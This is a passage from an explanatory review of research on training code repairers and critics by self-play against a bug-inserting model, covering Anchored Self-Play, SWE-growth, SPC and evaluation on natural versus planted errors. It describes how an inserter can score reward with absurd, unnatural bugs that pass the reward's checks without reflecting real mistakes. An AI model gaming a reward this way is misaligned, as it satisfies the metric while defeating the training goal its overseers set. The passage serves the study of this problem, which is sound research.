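3. The repairer makes four attempts to fix each valid bug, with the output of the failed tests to help it. An attempt earns one point if it passes every test.
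4. The inserter earns 1 if between one and three of the four attempts succeed, −0.2 if all or none do, and −1 if the bug was invalid.

These rewards don't depend on whether a programmer or a model would make the mistake by accident. An inserter could alter `overdue_fees` to add one cent whenever a loan is exactly seven days late. A test with such a loan would fail, and if the repairer fixed the function half the time, the inserter would earn the full reward. A failing test shows that the behavior has changed, but an absurd change can cause the failure as easily as a natural one.

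During training, the inserter's bugs became harder for a fixed repairer, and the repairer became better at fixing bugs from a fixed inserter. But repair rates on the benchmark rose and then fell, most clearly for bugs that people had planted or edited. Choi and colleagues call this *drift*. Giving the inserter and the repairer separate weights did not stop it, so they attribute it to the reward rather than to one model playing both roles.

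### Anchoring the inserter to reference bugs

Their remedy, Anchored Self-Play, uses a pool of 900 *reference bugs*. These come in equal numbers from the benchmark's four sources, but from different tasks than the benchmark's. Two of the sources are people who planted or edited bugs, so some of the reference bugs are not natural errors. The method adds two things to plain self-play.

The first is a similarity reward for the inserter. The software computes an embedding of the diff between the correct solution and the new bug. It measures the embedding's average similarity to the five nearest reference bugs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracts the inserter's recent average. The inserter receives 0.2 times the result on top of its difficulty reward. For example, if a bug scores 0.7 when the recent average is 0.6, the inserter earns an extra 0.02.

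Even a small similarity reward affects training, because training compares the four bugs written for the same task by subtracting their average reward and dividing by the spread. If all four are valid and of suitable difficulty, each earns 1 from the tests, and the similarity reward alone determines which ones the inserter learns to imitate. If one is invalid, it loses two points, which outweighs any difference in similarity.

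The other addition is mixing, where in some rounds the software gives the repairer a reference bug instead of a newly planted one. Only the repairer learns from these rounds, since the inserter didn't write the bug. When the researchers updated the inserter as well, the results got worse.

| Training | Average repair rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Plain self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs mixed in | 29.5% |
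| Self-play with the similarity reward | 30.9% |
| Anchored Self-Play, with both | 36.1% |

Each addition did little alone, but together they raised the average by seven points. A repairer trained with reference bugs alongside an inserter that didn't learn reached only 27.9%, so better examples for the repairer don't fully explain the gain. As few as 50 reference bugs helped, and using more helped further.

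Most of the improvement came on natural model errors. The repair rate for Qwen's own errors rose from 8.7% to 21.3%, while the rate for human-planted bugs rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, or about two programs out of 127. When the reference pool contained only human-planted bugs, the system did best on human-planted bugs but gained little or nothing on natural model errors.

The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. In the comparison with separate weights, plain self-play averaged only 20.9%, worse than no training, and Choi and colleagues don't explain the difference from 29.1%. The main test also used the same four sources as the reference pool. On DebugBench, whose bugs came from none of them, anchoring raised the repair rate only from 58.7% to 60.3%, so anchoring an inserter to one project's errors will probably help less in another project.

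### Rewarding bugs that teach something

A realistic bug can also be useless for training the repairer. In this kind of training, the model learns by comparing its successful attempts at a bug with its failures, so it needs some of each. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) planted bugs in real projects and examined 63 sets of four repair attempts. All four attempts failed in 47 sets and all four succeeded in three, so only 13 sets were useful.

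Most of the other systems described here treat a bug that is never repaired as a failure by the inserter. Liang and colleagues add a stronger model, the teacher, which does not change during training. It repaired the bug at least once in 17 of the 47 hopeless cases. Their inserter earns one point for a valid bug in either of two situations:

- The student, the model in training, fails every time, but the teacher succeeds at least half the time. The student then learns by imitating the teacher's successful repairs.
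- After that imitation, the student succeeds some of the time but less often than the teacher. The student then learns from its own attempts.

The inserter gets no points for other valid bugs. It loses a full point for an edit that breaks the project and 0.4 points for one that breaks the editing rules.

Starting from 101 real issues, this raised the student's success rate on SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 real programming tasks, from 27.7% to 31.7%. Self-play with the same teacher but the usual reward for the inserter reached 29.9%. That 1.8-point lead is small, since scores varied by about one point between evaluation runs. The two methods also trained the student on different selections of bugs, so the comparison can't show how much the new reward contributed. It doesn't measure the bugs' realism either, although the inserter's first training examples included real fixes in reverse, which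 may have given it a realistic start.

Anchored Self-Play and SWE-growth both train models to repair code, not to write critiques, and nobody has shown that their gains would carry over to a critic. Tests can score a repair, but a person or another model has to judge whether a critique describes the planted error. A critic's training also has to include correct work, because a critic trained only on faulty programs, as these repairers are, would learn to object to everything.

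### A critic trained against an inserter

*SPC* trained a critic on errors planted by an inserter, a model that alters steps in math solutions. Both models started as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The critic examined a mixture of wrong and correct steps and wrote a short critique ending in a verdict. If the critic caught a wrong step, it gained a point and the inserter lost one. If the critic missed the step, it lost a point and the inserter gained one. The inserter also lost a point if its step did no real damage to the solution.

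The researchers tested the critic on steps that people had labeled right or wrong in ordinary model solutions. On ProcessBench, its average score over wrong and correct steps rose from 70.8% before the contest to 76.8% after one round and 77.7% after two. This is the most direct evidence here that competing against an inserter can improve a critic on natural errors, though the score measures only the critic's verdicts, not its reasons for them.

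On DeltaBench, a set of longer solutions, the critic became less likely to object to both correct and wrong steps. It accepted 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%, but caught 52.8% of wrong steps, down from 64.0%. The average of the two rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, entirely because of fewer false alarms. On a third set, PRM800K, the critic improved on both measures.

The inserter and critic also had to be well matched. After one round, the inserter fooled the critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the ProcessBench score to 72.0%. The researchers then matched the inserter with the earlier, weaker critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Adding the games against this weaker critic to the first round's data produced the final score of 77.7%.

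The inserter was first trained on pairs of correct and incorrect steps from PRM800K, which gave it a realistic starting point. The critic was also trained on human-labeled steps before the contest began. The result therefore doesn't show that a critic can learn to find natural errors from planted ones alone.

### Testing with a different inserter

If researchers set aside some of the inserter's errors for testing, as they do with most training data, the critic can't memorise those errors, but it can still learn the inserter's habits from the rest. He and colleagues first tested their critic on new planted bugs, and its near-perfect score did not predict how it would do on real ones.

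Covering the right kinds of error may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained small models to detect mistakes in their own multiplication and Sudoku solutions. They planted one to four errors in a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with a statement that it was a mistake, then the correct step. To test a model, they cut a solution off just after an error and checked whether the model's next line contained such a statement.

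Gemma 3 1B recognised 83% of planted errors in multiplication but only 20% of natural ones, which came from a copy of the same model trained on correct solutions. Yet when the researchers drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, the planted errors included the exact natural error in 99% of cases. The gap was wider for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Sudoku, where it recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones.

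Wu and colleagues concluded that natural errors depend on context, unlike randomly planted ones. A model tends to make errors where it rates the wrong digit as likely, and it is also least likely to detect them there. A critic reviewing work it didn't produce may be less affected, and a large model may generalise better than one with a billion parameters. But testing these models only on errors from the inserter used in training would have made the method appear to work.

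Tests on planted bugs can still be useful during development. Allamanis and colleagues found that improvements on randomly planted bugs often came with improvements on real ones. For one type of detector, the four training methods ranked in the same order on both. But the size of a gain on random bugs was a poor guide to the size of the gain on real ones. Training on bugs chosen by the selector instead of random ones raised the score on random bugs by only 0.2 points, from 69.4% to 69.6%, but raised the score on real bugs by three points, from 21.2% to 24.2%. A team that tested only on random bugs would probably have dropped the selector.

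New errors from the training inserter are therefore useful for checking that training is working at all. To find out what the critic has learned, an evaluator needs natural errors, or at least errors from an inserter that played no part in the critic's development, including in choosing between versions of it. For most of the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues measured progress mainly on the contractors' bugs, so even design decisions that involved no training may have favored catching bugs of that kind.
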